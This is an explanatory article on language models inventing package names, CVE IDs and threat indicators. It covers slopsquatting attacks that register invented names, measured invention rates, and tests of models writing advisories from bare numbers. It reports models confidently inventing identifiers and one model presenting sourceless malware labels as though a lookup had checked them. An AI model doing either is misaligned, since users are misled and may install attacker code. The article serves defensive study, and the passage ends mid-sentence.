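# Fabricated identifiers and threat intelligence in AI-generated security work

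## Security identifiers and how language models invent them

A fabricated identifier is a name or number that a language model writes in the correct form but that refers to nothing. In computer security, the usual examples are software packages that nobody has published, vulnerability numbers that nobody has assigned, and web addresses or file fingerprints that have no connection to a real attack. They matter because people and programs act on identifiers. When a programmer types a package name, the computer installs whatever it finds under that name, and a firewall blocks the addresses on its list. Often an invented identifier leads only to a wasted search, but if an attacker has noticed the name and placed malicious code under it, that code can end up on the user's machine.

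Language models now write much of the text that carries these identifiers, from install instructions to vulnerability reports. Readers can't detect fabricated identifiers by tone. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that fabricated vulnerability numbers appear with the same confidence as genuine analysis. Even strong models invent identifiers. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five such models in April 2026 and found that 3.6 to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist.

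A "security artifact" is anything passed along in security work for a person, a conventional program or an agent to act on, whether a single package name or a whole report about an attack. An agent is a language model that can run commands, fetch files or change systems on its own.

### Who issues the identifiers and what they set off

A package is a bundle of reusable code. Programmers publish packages in a package registry, a public store from which one command installs software by name. The two largest are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Publishers can choose any name that isn't already taken. According to Churilov, anyone with an email address can register a name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Anyone can also look up a name on the registry's website, but Python code may call a package by a different name from the one in the registry. For example, a program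 that begins with "import yaml" needs the package PyYAML.

The install command fetches the package and everything it depends on. For years npm also ran any setup scripts in those packages, so a bad package could act before anyone used it. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that the new version would run such scripts only where a project allows them, and Gooding (2026) reported its release on July 8 in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. The change removes one route to harm, but a package's main code still runs once a program loads it. A companion command, npx, downloads a package and runs it in one step. It asks for confirmation first, but Charlie Eriksen points out in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that agents and most people simply give it.

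A CVE ID is the public number of one software vulnerability. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international program that publishes its rules in the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). A CNA is an organisation that the program has authorised to assign CVE IDs. Many are software companies that number the flaws in their own products. Higher-level bodies give CNAs blocks of numbers in advance, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The entry for a number is called a CVE record. It must name a product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw and link to at least one public reference. Anyone can read it at cve.org.

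The US standards institute NIST runs the NVD, which lists the same records and adds which products and versions have the flaw and how severe it is on CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10. Vulnerability scanners compare a company's software with this data and flag any matches, and many companies set their repair deadlines by the score. Because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced in April that it would still list every CVE but add details promptly only to those that meet its priority criteria. A record without an NVD score may therefore be genuine.

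An advisory is a notice that describes a vulnerability, the versions affected and the fix. Usually the supplier writes it, but researchers and government agencies also do. Under the CVE Program's rules, a supplier that acts as a CNA must have a public place for this information that requires no login. Databases such as GitHub's also collect advisories, and tools that monitor a project's dependencies use them to propose upgrades, sometimes as ready-made code changes.

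Domains, IP addresses and file hashes appear mainly as indicators of compromise (IoCs), the technical traces of an attack that defenders use to search for it or block it. A threat report lists these traces and explains who was behind the attack and how it worked. Security products load indicators from shared lists and then block connections or quarantine files without human review.

Domains, IP addresses and file hashes come from different sources, so a lookup can establish different things about each. Registrars sell domains, and a central registry for each ending, such as .com, lists those in use. Regional internet registries assign blocks of IP addresses to network operators. Most combinations of four numbers from 0 to 255 fall within an assigned block, so an IP address that a model makes up will often belong to an innocent party. A hash is a fixed-length string that a program computes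 from a file's contents, without any issuing body; the common SHA-256 type has 64 characters. Defenders can search malware databases for a hash, but no register covers all the world's files, so a hash with no matches may be invented or may belong to new malware.

A fabricated web address can also combine a real domain with an invented path. The programming language Go uses web addresses as package names, and *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the github.com addresses its models produced for Go packages were false because the models had made up the repository.

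### Why a model produces well-formed identifiers that refer to nothing

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. It doesn't check names against a registry unless it uses a search tool, so a likely name may or may not be real. The programmer Andrew Nesbitt gives the example of a model that writes "import yaml_parser" because the phrase looks like what usually follows a request to read YAML files.

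The package name react-codeshift blends the names of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code automatically: jscodeshift, from Facebook, and react-codemod, from the team behind the React framework. Eriksen found it in instruction files that a language model had written for agents, complete with plausible options and file paths, but nobody had ever published a package by that name. The name follows the conventions of its field, which is how the model could arrive at it.

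Churilov suggests two reasons why different models invent the same name. The first is that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package informally, and AI developers all train their models on much the same pages. The second is that models apply naming conventions too broadly. For example, the Ember framework has internal modules with names like @ember/service, which look exactly like installable npm packages, but Ember ships them only inside its main package.

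Language models get CVE numbers wrong for nearly the opposite reason, because the numbers have so little pattern to learn. For example, CVE-1900-48213 refers to nothing, since the CVE Program reserves the prefix CVE-1900 for examples and tests. It still passes the strict format test in *Technical Guidance for Handling the New CVE ID Syntax* (2014), published by MITRE, the non-profit that acts as the program's secretariat. The test requires the letters CVE, a four-digit year and a sequence number of at least four digits. In 2013 the program's board considered adding a check digit, like the last digit of a credit card number, to expose copying errors, but voted for a format without one. With a check digit, about nine in ten random numbers would have been recognisably invalid. Without it, a correctly formatted ID shows only that the writer has seen CVE IDs before.

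Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the general theory. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Suppose a model's own probabilities serve as the judge, on a test that mixes true statements and random plausible errors half and half. Then the rate at which the model writes errors has a floor:

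error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − V/E − δ

Here V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements, and δ is the model's calibration error, which measures how far its probabilities depart from frequencies in the training text. When erroneous statements far outnumber valid ones and the model is well calibrated, the last two terms are close to zero. A model that cannot tell true from false in some area will then write falsehoods there, even if its training text contained no errors.

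The paper's main example is birthdays. Nothing about a person predicts the date, so a model that hasn't seen it often enough has to guess among 365 dates. The paper derives a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same argument applies to vulnerability numbers. A model can often guess the year from context, but nothing about a flaw predicts its sequence number, and a single year has tens of thousands of them. Famous vulnerabilities appear in thousands of articles, while an obscure one may appear in a single advisory.

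Kalai and colleagues stress that models don't have to invent answers, because they can say "I don't know". They attribute the persistence of guessing to the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) supports the idea that models react to how a name looks. The researchers gave 17 models with downloadable weights programming requests that nobody could fulfil, some of which named a package that did not exist. The models caught misspelled versions of real names 86% of the time, but wrote code for fictional, correctly spelled names 94% of the time. When asked about the nonexistent npm package dotenv-vault-lite, the largest model supplied an install command, a list of options and a security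 tip, and 16 of the 17 models fell for the same request. Another model credited a fictional package to Microsoft, which takes away the reader's reason to check.

Larger models failed less often, but the improvement depended on the type of request. When a request contradicted a theorem or itself, the failure rate fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest. When a request involved something plausible that does not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. A larger model can work out that something is impossible, but it can't tell by reasoning alone whether someone has published a package. Because the user supplied the false name in these tests, they measure how readily models accept an invented name and are weaker evidence of how often models invent one themselves.

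### Five kinds of error

People often call all of these failures hallucinations. They need separate names because the obvious safeguard, an existence check, catches only some of them. An existence check looks for the identifier's entry in the authoritative registry.

| Error | Meaning | Does an existence check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | A well-formed name or number that refers to nothing when the model writes it | Yes |
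| Wrong identifier | A real name or number that belongs to something other than what the text says | No |
| Altered copy | An identifier that changed while a model was copying or converting it, such as a hash with one wrong character | Only if the changed form belongs to nothing |
| False record | An official entry whose number is real but whose content is untrue | No |
| Claimed name | An invented identifier that somebody has since registered | No |

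The same question can produce both nonexistent CVE IDs and real ones that belong to other vulnerabilities. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT write advisories for 100 fake CVE IDs and then asked it which CVE ID each advisory described. In 90% of cases, it gave an ID that did not exist. In the other 10%, it gave a real ID, which necessarily belonged to another vulnerability but would have passed an existence check.

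Identifiers were copied incorrectly before language models existed. When CVE IDs outgrew four-digit sequence numbers, MITRE warned that some software would shorten CVE-2014-12345 to CVE-2014-1234, a valid ID for a different flaw. It left CVE-2014-1000 to CVE-2014-1199 unassigned so that the first such truncations would produce a visible error, but the rest of the range has no such protection.

False records can arise because a CNA has to decide on the evidence it has. Under the CVE Program's rules, it should assign a number when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, and lean towards assigning one if it still cannot decide after an honest effort. Someone who believes they have found a flaw can also get a number from MITRE, a CNA of last resort, before telling the supplier. Disputes more often come after publication than before it. The policy makes sense for a system meant to give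 people a common way to refer to a problem, but it means a CVE ID proves only that somebody reported something.

On January 14, 2026, Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift with an empty package before an attacker could, which moved it from the top row of the table to the bottom. After that, any tool that checked only whether the package existed would have accepted it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call this the illusion of verification, and add that an attacker can also supply convincing documentation and a fake project page.

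An existence check can also make a genuine CVE number look invented, because a CNA may give out the number before the public entry appears. According to VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority*, the details can take several hours to show up on cve.org and in the NVD, and longer at weekends.

Catching errors that an existence check misses requires a content check, which tests whether the text's claims about the identifier are true. This may involve reading the package's code, comparing a CVE record with the flaw in question, or running the test case that is supposed to trigger the bug. A content check takes far more work than a lookup.

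### Slopsquatting and its older relatives

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that models invent, so that people or agents who follow the model install it. Other attacks also trick someone into installing the wrong package, but the mistake has a different source. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name close to a popular one and waits for someone to mistype the popular name. Dependency confusion exploits a badly configured install tool, not a mistake by the developer or a model. In Nesbitt's example, a company has a private package called acme-utils at version 1.2.0. An attacker publishes a package of the same name on npm as version 99.0.0, and the tool installs that one because its version number is higher.

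A package name's spelling does not always show which attack the name suits. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, and 54 of them were one character away from the name of a registered package. Such a name fits the typosquatting pattern that a registry's filters check for, even though a person who copies it from a model has made no typo.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado documented attacks of this kind in 2023, before the term "slopsquatting" existed. By Nesbitt's account, the name came out of a conversation in April 2025 with Seth Larson, a developer in residence at the Python Software Foundation. They were discussing registries' logs of requests for packages that do not exist, which would show which invented names people were trying to install and so which were most useful to an attacker. Nesbitt remarked that the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting",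 and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Informal discussion on 'slopsquatting' and package hallucination attacks* (2025) explains that the word combines "AI slop", slang for careless machine-made content, with "typosquatting". The term spread within days, with Gooding (2025) explaining it to readers on April 8 and Willison (2025) reposting the definition, including its credit to Larson, on April 12.

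### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Research on fabricated identifiers takes several forms, and people often quote a result from one as if it settled a question studied in another.

Researchers measure how often models invent identifiers by giving them many ordinary requests and counting the false identifiers in the replies. The resulting rates describe the models and prompts tested, and they depend heavily on how the errors are counted. When Churilov replaced an outdated list of packages with checks against the live registries, and stopped treating correct import names as inventions, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per package mention or per answer. For GPT-5.4-mini, 5.0% of package mentions were false, but only 2.2% of answers contained a false one, partly because the model declined nearly a third of the requests.

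In a controlled test, researchers know the right answer beforehand and vary the conditions. Dasu and colleagues, for example, paired impossible requests with solvable ones that differed by a small edit, which rules out that a model refuses everything or nothing. Such tests are good for finding what provokes errors, but their percentages are a poor guide to daily use because the questions are designed to provoke errors.

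A demonstration carries out an attack, usually with a harmless payload. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated dependency confusion and, according to Nesbitt, ran his code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. This showed that the attack works in practice, but not whether criminals use it.

In a field observation, Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 package names that models had invented had been registered about six months later, at least one of them with malware. The motive for a registration is usually unclear from such data, because researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them.

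Case reports follow one event closely. Eriksen traced the name react-codeshift to a single batch of 47 machine-written instruction files from October 2025, and could therefore show how it had spread. Such reports are the best evidence of how an error spreads and what harm it does. Because people write up the striking cases, they are also the worst evidence of how often such errors occur.

Trials of defences compare error rates with and without a safeguard. One common safeguard is grounding, which makes the model take identifiers from a retrieved source rather than from memory. Trials should also report any harm to the model's other work. When Spracklen and colleagues retrained models on examples free of invented packages, the rate of invention fell by more than 80%, but the quality of the code dropped noticeably.

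## Measured rates of invented package names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large count of invented package names. They presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, but they tested the leading models of January 2024, so the figures are dated. The figures still matter because later researchers have reused the questions and much of the method, so newer models can be compared with older ones.

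### The 2024 baseline

The team gave each model about 19,200 programming questions per language. Half were the most upvoted Stack Overflow questions under 240 topic tags. For the other half, the team had a language model write a coding task from the published description of each of the most popular packages. Fourteen models answered in both Python and JavaScript and two only in Python, which gave 576,000 code samples.

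A program's import statements don't reliably show which packages it needs (for example, "import yaml" requires the package PyYAML), so the researchers gathered names in three other ways. They read any install commands in the answer, gave the code back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages it required, and showed the model the original question again and asked which packages would help. Install commands appeared in only 7% of the output, so most of the names came from asking the models. The researchers then compared every name with complete lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 10, 2024, and counted any missing name as invented.

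The models named 2.23 million packages, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The commercial models, all from OpenAI, had an average rate of 5.2%, while the open models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The lowest rate among the open models was 13.63%, from the smallest version of DeepSeek Coder. These are minimum figures, because the comparison counted an invented name as real if somebody had already registered it by January 2024.

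Most of the 76,489 distinct names that models invented for Python were not misspellings. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, and nearly half differed by six or more. Packages that had once existed but since disappeared accounted for fewer than 0.2% of the names. Names that exist on npm but not on PyPI made up 8.7%, and an existence check catches these only if it queries PyPI.

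The researchers also tried to make the models' choice of words less random. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls this randomness, slightly reduced the rate of invented names, but restricting the models to their most probable words slightly raised it. This suggests that invented names are often the models' most probable outputs rather than a result of random selection.

### Names that come back

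An attacker who registers an invented package name gains nothing unless a model gives the same name to somebody else. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took 500 questions that had led to an invented package and asked the model each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, one to nine times in 18%, and never in 39%.

That split helps an attacker, who can rerun a question a few times and register only the names that recur. Churilov estimates that collecting about 200,000 answers costs around $1,160 in fees to the AI companies, and registering a package is free.

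The 43% figure covers only Python and four models, the most capable of which was GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers tested only questions that had already produced an invented name, so the figure isn't the share of all questions that lead to a persistent false name. They also repeated each question word for word, whereas programmers with the same problem will phrase it differently. Churilov's replication can't fill these gaps because each model was asked each question only once.

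The closest recent evidence concerns invented names for agent skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models repeated particular invented names in up to 7.8 of 10 runs, and that models from different companies invented identical names. The 500 most frequent names accounted for 57% of all cases in the repeat experiment. Skills come from different places than packages, so these percentages don't carry over to packages, but they do show that models newer than those of 2024 still repeat invented names.

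### Five newer models

For the replication, Churilov put the 2024 questions to five models from four companies between April 22 and 28, 2026, and collected 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov looked up each candidate name on the live registries with two independent methods, then repeated both at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups failed to find it. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the answer, and still counted the name as invented if the package was created after the answer.

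The first three columns of figures give the percentage of package mentions that were invented, and the fourth gives the percentage of answers with at least one invented name.

| Model | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | All mentions | Answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
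| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate per mention, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The differences among the other three models are small enough to be chance. All five rates lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%, so the newer models were about as reliable in this respect as the best of the older ones. The large change is among open models. DeepSeek V3.2, which has downloadable weights, has a rate within the range of its commercial rivals, whereas the rate for open models was once four times as high as for commercial ones.

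The rates from the two years are only roughly comparable. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking models to list packages, while Churilov took them from the install commands and import statements in the models' answers. A model asked for a list may be more likely to guess than one that is writing code. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates of invented names.

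Haiku invented fewer package names than Sonnet, which is unexpected because smaller models in a family usually invent more. Churilov first attributed the difference partly to extended thinking, a mode in which a model reasons at length before it answers, but withdrew that explanation because the test software had never switched the mode on for either model. Differences in later training might be responsible, but the study can't test that.

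Refusals, which include any answer without usable code, explain why GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer. Excluding them raises its rate from 2.15% to about 3.1% of answers, which puts it in the middle of the five models. The questions it did answer may also be atypical. Churilov ran this model only at its lowest reasoning setting, to save money. A refusal offers little protection if the programmer rephrases the question until the model answers.

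Every model invented more names for Python than for JavaScript. The gap was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points per mention. It was wider per answer, with invented names in 3.9 to 5.9% of Python answers and 0.6 to 1.1% of JavaScript answers. In 2024 the order was reversed, with averages of 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript. Churilov suggests that models have since learned npm's naming style more thoroughly than Python's, which mixes underscores, dots and hyphens and often gives a package and its module different names.

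Part of the gap may come from how the rates are measured. npm has about 4.2 million registered names and PyPI about 857,000, so a guessed name is more likely to match an existing package on npm, and a lookup counts a match as correct. However, npm was already much the larger registry in 2024, so its size can't explain the reversal. Small models don't show a consistent order either. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with one to eight billion parameters. Four had a higher rate in JavaScript than in Python, three had a higher rate in Python, and one had equally high rates in both.

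### The names that all five models invent

The five models in Churilov's study invented 2,282 distinct names, 104 of which were invented by all five. These shared names make up fewer than 5% of the total but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. Someone trying to exploit or block invented names can therefore cover many of these mentions with a short list.

This is consistent with Spracklen and colleagues' finding that 81% of distinct invented names came from only one of their 16 models. Models produce many names that no other model repeats, and a small core that several models produce repeatedly. The 81% figure counts each name once, however often it appears, so it mostly reflects the rare names. The percentage of mentions shows what users are likely to meet.

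Churilov also compared the models in pairs, dividing the number of names that both had invented by the number that either had invented. This overlap averaged 22%. It was highest between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 of 1,005 names, or 34%. The data aren't enough to tell whether similar training text or shared naming habits caused the overlap.

A shared name is more useful to an attacker because one registration can reach the customers of several AI companies. No company can remove the problem by retraining only its own model. Outsiders cannot register some of the 104 names. Sixteen are npm names, and the security company Socket judged that an outsider could register twelve of them. The other four are in a part of the registry reserved for the Ember project. The remaining 88 are Python names. PyPI refuses certain names, and Churilov has asked which of the 88 it would accept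 but does not give a number.

### How the method of counting changes the rate

Churilov published three earlier versions of the study, with rates of 4.62 to 6.10% and 127 shared names. The November 2026 version replaces all of those figures. The mistakes behind the earlier figures can inflate any count of this kind.

The count of invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 1,394 in the earlier versions to 1,098 in the new one. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were correct import names of real packages. Another 51 named packages that existed when the model answered but were missing from the old lists. A further 44 were strings that no registry would accept, for example because they contained a space, so no attacker could have claimed them. Nearly all of the remaining 12 were names whose status Churilov couldn't determine.

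The correction for import names has an exception. Churilov kept a name among the candidates if the model wrote it even once in an install command. A name that is harmless elsewhere in an answer can be dangerous there, because the command would fetch whatever somebody had registered under exactly that name.

The errors also affected the list of shared names. Twenty-six of its Python entries had come only from correct import statements. A defender who used the earlier list as a blocklist would have warned people about working code.

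Djire and colleagues found a different source of false alarms. Python's built-in modules, such as os and math, don't need to be installed and aren't listed on PyPI, so a simple lookup marks them as invented when a model includes them in its list of packages. Removing this error lowered the average Python rate of the eight small models from 32.3% to 24.7%. With one of the defences they tested, the error was 9.4 percentage points, so it could also distort a comparison between defences. But the same correction removed no names when Churilov applied it. The size of the error depends on how a study collects its names, so a correction calculated for one data set can't simply be subtracted from another.

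Even the ranking of models can depend on the method. In 2024 tests, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek Coder had the lowest rate of all the open models, including its larger versions. Djire and colleagues asked for only a list of packages rather than code and got the opposite order, with 39.2% for the 1.3-billion version and 20.9% for the 6.7-billion version. Results for the same commercial models have also varied widely. Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% for GPT-3.5 and 4.05% for GPT-4, while Lanyado's preliminary tests had found 24.2% and 22.2%.

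In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust and found invented packages in responses to 0.22 to 46.15% of prompts, with larger models generally doing better. Because they measured the rate per prompt, a response with five false names counted the same as a response with one. They built each prompt by joining a programming task to one of a few set phrases, including one that asks for five libraries that do the task. That request can lead a model to invent names to complete the list. It is fairly realistic, but a test that uses it often will produce a higher rate than one built from ordinary coding questions.

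Some errors make models look better than they are. Churilov's software recognised only the standard install commands for PyPI and npm, so it missed packages that an answer listed in a requirements file or installed with another tool. All these counts also come from checking whether a name exists, so they are little use for measuring how often models give an identifier that is real but wrong.

### From one answer to twenty

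A few percent per answer sounds small, but programmers ask many questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.75% of answers contained at least one invented name. If p is the rate per answer and n is the number of answers, the chance of meeting at least one invented name is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 20 answers at a rate of 2.75%, this gives 1 − 0.9725²⁰, or about 43%. The chance is about 65% at Sonnet's Python rate of 5.11%, and about 11% at its JavaScript rate of 0.60%. Because Sonnet refused nearly a fifth of the questions, the chance rises from 43% to about 50% for 20 answers that were not refusals.

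The calculation assumes that every answer carries the same risk, that the questions resemble those in the test, and that errors in different answers are independent. Independence is the weakest assumption. The repeat test suggests that if someone asks the same question 20 times, an invented name will often appear every time or not at all, so the chance of seeing at least one is well below 43%. The 43% figure fits 20 unrelated questions better than 20 attempts at one problem.

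The rate also varies with the topic. In Churilov's data, 2.3% of package mentions were invented for long-popular Stack Overflow questions and 3.1% for recent ones. Rates were higher for tasks that a language model had written from package descriptions, at 4.8% for older packages and 5.4% for newer ones. Someone working with a new and obscure framework should therefore expect more invented package names than someone writing a routine script.

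The 43% is also not the chance of an attack, since most invented names remain unclaimed.

### Small models, newer models and agents with search

Churilov did not test small models or agents that can look things up, and warns that the results apply only to leading models. Other researchers have studied some of these systems, but with less comparable methods.

People run small models on their own computers, often to save money or keep code private. Djire and colleagues tested eight such models and found that between 16.1% (Mistral 7B) and 47.9% (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) of the packages they recommended did not exist. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Python had the lowest rate overall. Rates were higher for Ruby and Rust, which have smaller registries, and the smallest Qwen model invented 63% of its Rust packages. The models had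 to answer with a list of packages, so these rates probably overstate how often they would invent packages in ordinary code.

Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison with Churilov in *Harmless Yet Harmful*. They studied an attack on coding agents, but as a control they also ran the models with a harmless skill file on the Python questions from 2024. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, included an invented package in 3.5 to 9.5% of its answers, depending on the set of questions. The low end is close to the rates of the leading models in Churilov's test, which ranged from 3.9 to 5.9% for Python. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has nearly as many parameters, but its rate was 36 to 50%. A single rate therefore can't describe all local models, and size alone is a poor guide to how often a model invents packages.

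The wording of the request also affects the rate. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B had failure rates of 0 to 10% on routine tasks and 40 to 73% on bait questions, although the detector also flagged some registered packages that looked suspicious. An average over a mixed set of questions therefore depends mostly on the share that were bait.

Evidence on the newest models is limited. The most recent model in Churilov's test dates from March 2026, and later studies of package names concentrate on small or older models. The age of the DeepSeek model is uncertain because DeepSeek's service returned a label for a newer version, V4 Flash, during the test period. The lowest rate hardly changed between 2024 and April 2026, but that alone doesn't show how models released since then behave.

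Agents with search can look up a package name before they use it. To see how much this helps, Park had a model write 100 web programming tasks for *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro. Each task combined at least four advanced subjects and called for the latest Python libraries. Eleven language models working without search invented no packages on most of the tasks, but invented two to four on some that combined several new libraries.

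Park then took the ten tasks with the most invented names and ran them by hand in three coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex invented roughly half as many names as the plain models. Cursor, which Park had connected to live documentation and web search, invented the fewest, though still some. Because Park chose the tasks for their high counts, rerunning the plain models would probably have shown part of the same drop. Ten tasks are also too few to give a reliable rate.

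Search introduced some new errors. Cursor sometimes found a real JavaScript tool and presented its name as a Python package. In a separate trial, Park asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent built around web search, for a simple web application. The application failed when Park ran it, and the agent's fix was to install a package that did not exist.

Hsu and colleagues found lower rates in their control runs, which covered more ordinary work. Three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands) invented packages in 1.1 to 2.0% of cases. In separate tasks that recorded the agents' actions, they ran the install command for such packages 1.1 to 3.3% of the time. The paper's experiments use Qwen2.5-Coder-32B unless it states otherwise, so these agents may not have been running a leading model.

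An agent's installation attempts are better evidence of invented package names than its finished program. When a package doesn't exist, the install command fails, and the agent can try something else and deliver code that shows no trace of the mistake. The same command would install an attacker's package if the attacker had already registered the name.

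## Controlled tests with vulnerability identifiers, indicators and threat reports

Unlike a count of fabricated packages, a test with vulnerabilities or indicators has to check whether an identifier is correct in context as well as whether it exists. A real CVE ID attached to the wrong flaw can lead people to patch the wrong software, and a real IP address that no attacker used can end up on a blocklist. In some controlled tests, a model answers from memory, while in others it extracts details from a report or copies an indicator into another format. Error rates differ so much between these tasks that a single "hallucination rate" for threat intelligence would mean little.

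### Advisories written from a number alone

*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* tested ChatGPT with 100 real CVE IDs and 100 fake ones. The researchers drew the real IDs at random from GitHub's advisory database and generated the fakes with a script, keeping only numbers that the NVD did not list. They entered each ID into ChatGPT with a template that asked for a title, affected product and version, severity, weakness type, publication date and description. One evaluator then read the results and marked an advisory "reliable" if somebody might believe it.

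ChatGPT received that label for 96 of the 100 real IDs and 97 of the 100 fake ones. The researchers also asked it whether the fake IDs were real, and it flagged none of them.

The advisories for real IDs were nearly all wrong too. The evaluator compared each one with the original in GitHub's database and rated 95 "totally different", meaning unrelated. Three were somewhat related but got most of the information wrong, and two overlapped more, but none was mostly correct. Someone who looked up a real vulnerability this way would almost always have read about a different flaw, with a severity and version numbers included.

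The evaluator marked advisories down for inconsistencies, such as a publication year that differed from the year in the CVE ID. Genuine advisories can also have this mismatch. The paper's own example of a real entry, CVE-2016-3722, is a flaw in the Jenkins automation server that GitHub's database lists as published in May 2022. A reader who relies on matching years can therefore reject a real advisory or accept a fabricated one.

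ChatGPT did far better at the reverse task, supplying the right CVE ID in 94 of 100 cases when given the text of a real advisory. This is probably because a description names a product, a version and a kind of flaw, which a model can match with pages from its training, while a bare number gives it almost nothing to match. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the advisories it had written for real IDs, it returned the original ID only once in 100 attempts, as one would expect if those advisories did not describe the original vulnerabilities.

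The researchers ran the test between April and June 2024 and used a template to instruct ChatGPT to return the labelled fields "without other text", which discouraged warnings. The figures are for a chatbot of that time answering from memory. A model that looks up each number may do much better.

### Why a plausible advisory is no evidence

Suppose a company has 1,000 CVE IDs, of which 10% are fake, and asks a model to write an advisory for each. At the rates measured for ChatGPT, 97 of the 100 fakes and 864 of the 900 real IDs would get a plausible advisory. The chance that an ID with a plausible advisory is fake is then:

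97 / (97 + 864) ≈ 10.1%

The probability was already 10% before anybody read the advisory, so the company learned nothing from reading it. The extra 0.1 points come from a difference of one advisory in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance.

The same holds for any share of fakes. If f is the share, the formula is:

P(fake, given a plausible advisory) = 0.97f / (0.97f + 0.96(1 − f))

The two rates, 0.97 and 0.96, are so close that the answer always stays near f. If half the IDs were fake, a plausible advisory would leave the chance at 50.3%.

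Discarding the implausible advisories would not help either, because the company would lose 36 real IDs to remove 3 fake ones.

Plausibility would be useful evidence that an ID is real only if ChatGPT wrote plausible text much less often for fake IDs than for real ones. If it had written plausible advisories for only 10 of the 100 fake IDs, the chance that a plausible advisory was based on a fake ID would fall to 10 / (10 + 864), or about 1.1%.

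Even these figures make the advisories look better than they are, because they count a case as harmless whenever the ID is real. Only 5 of the 100 advisories for real IDs had any connection with the original. At that rate, about 45 of the advisories for the company's 900 real IDs would have some link to the right flaw.

### Indicators judged from memory

Models have similar trouble judging indicators of compromise (IoCs) without looking them up. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) tested several models on 303 possible indicators, 251 of them malicious, asking whether each was an IoC. Google's Gemini models recognised a good share of the malicious ones but did poorly on the harmless ones. The models also struggled with domain names.

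The good result on malicious items proves little, because a program that answered "yes" every time would catch all 251 and be right about 83% of the list. Only the 52 harmless items can show whether a model can tell malicious items from harmless ones or just tends to say "yes". On a real network, where most addresses are harmless, that tendency would produce many false alarms.

The prompt may have encouraged this, because it opened with the claim that the model could detect all indicators of compromise. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* describes a similar tendency in code review, where models given harmless code still write vulnerability reports, as if the request required them to find something.

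File hashes are harder still, because nothing in the string shows what the file does. A diary entry from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, reproduces a model's analysis of ten hashes. Lookup pages had returned only a request to enable JavaScript. The model wrote that it had no threat intelligence on the hashes, yet it gave them malware family names that had no source. It also advised isolating the host, which might have been a sensible precaution.

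A reader might mistake such an analysis for the result of a successful lookup. The survey's term for a closely related failure is "tool-use confabulation", in which an agent runs a tool and then misreads or invents its output. This kind of error is harder to notice than a plain guess because the text looks as though a tool had checked it.

### Reading real threat reports

A model with a threat report in front of it doesn't need to remember the answer. It has to find the right details and leave out the rest. Researchers usually score this with two measures:

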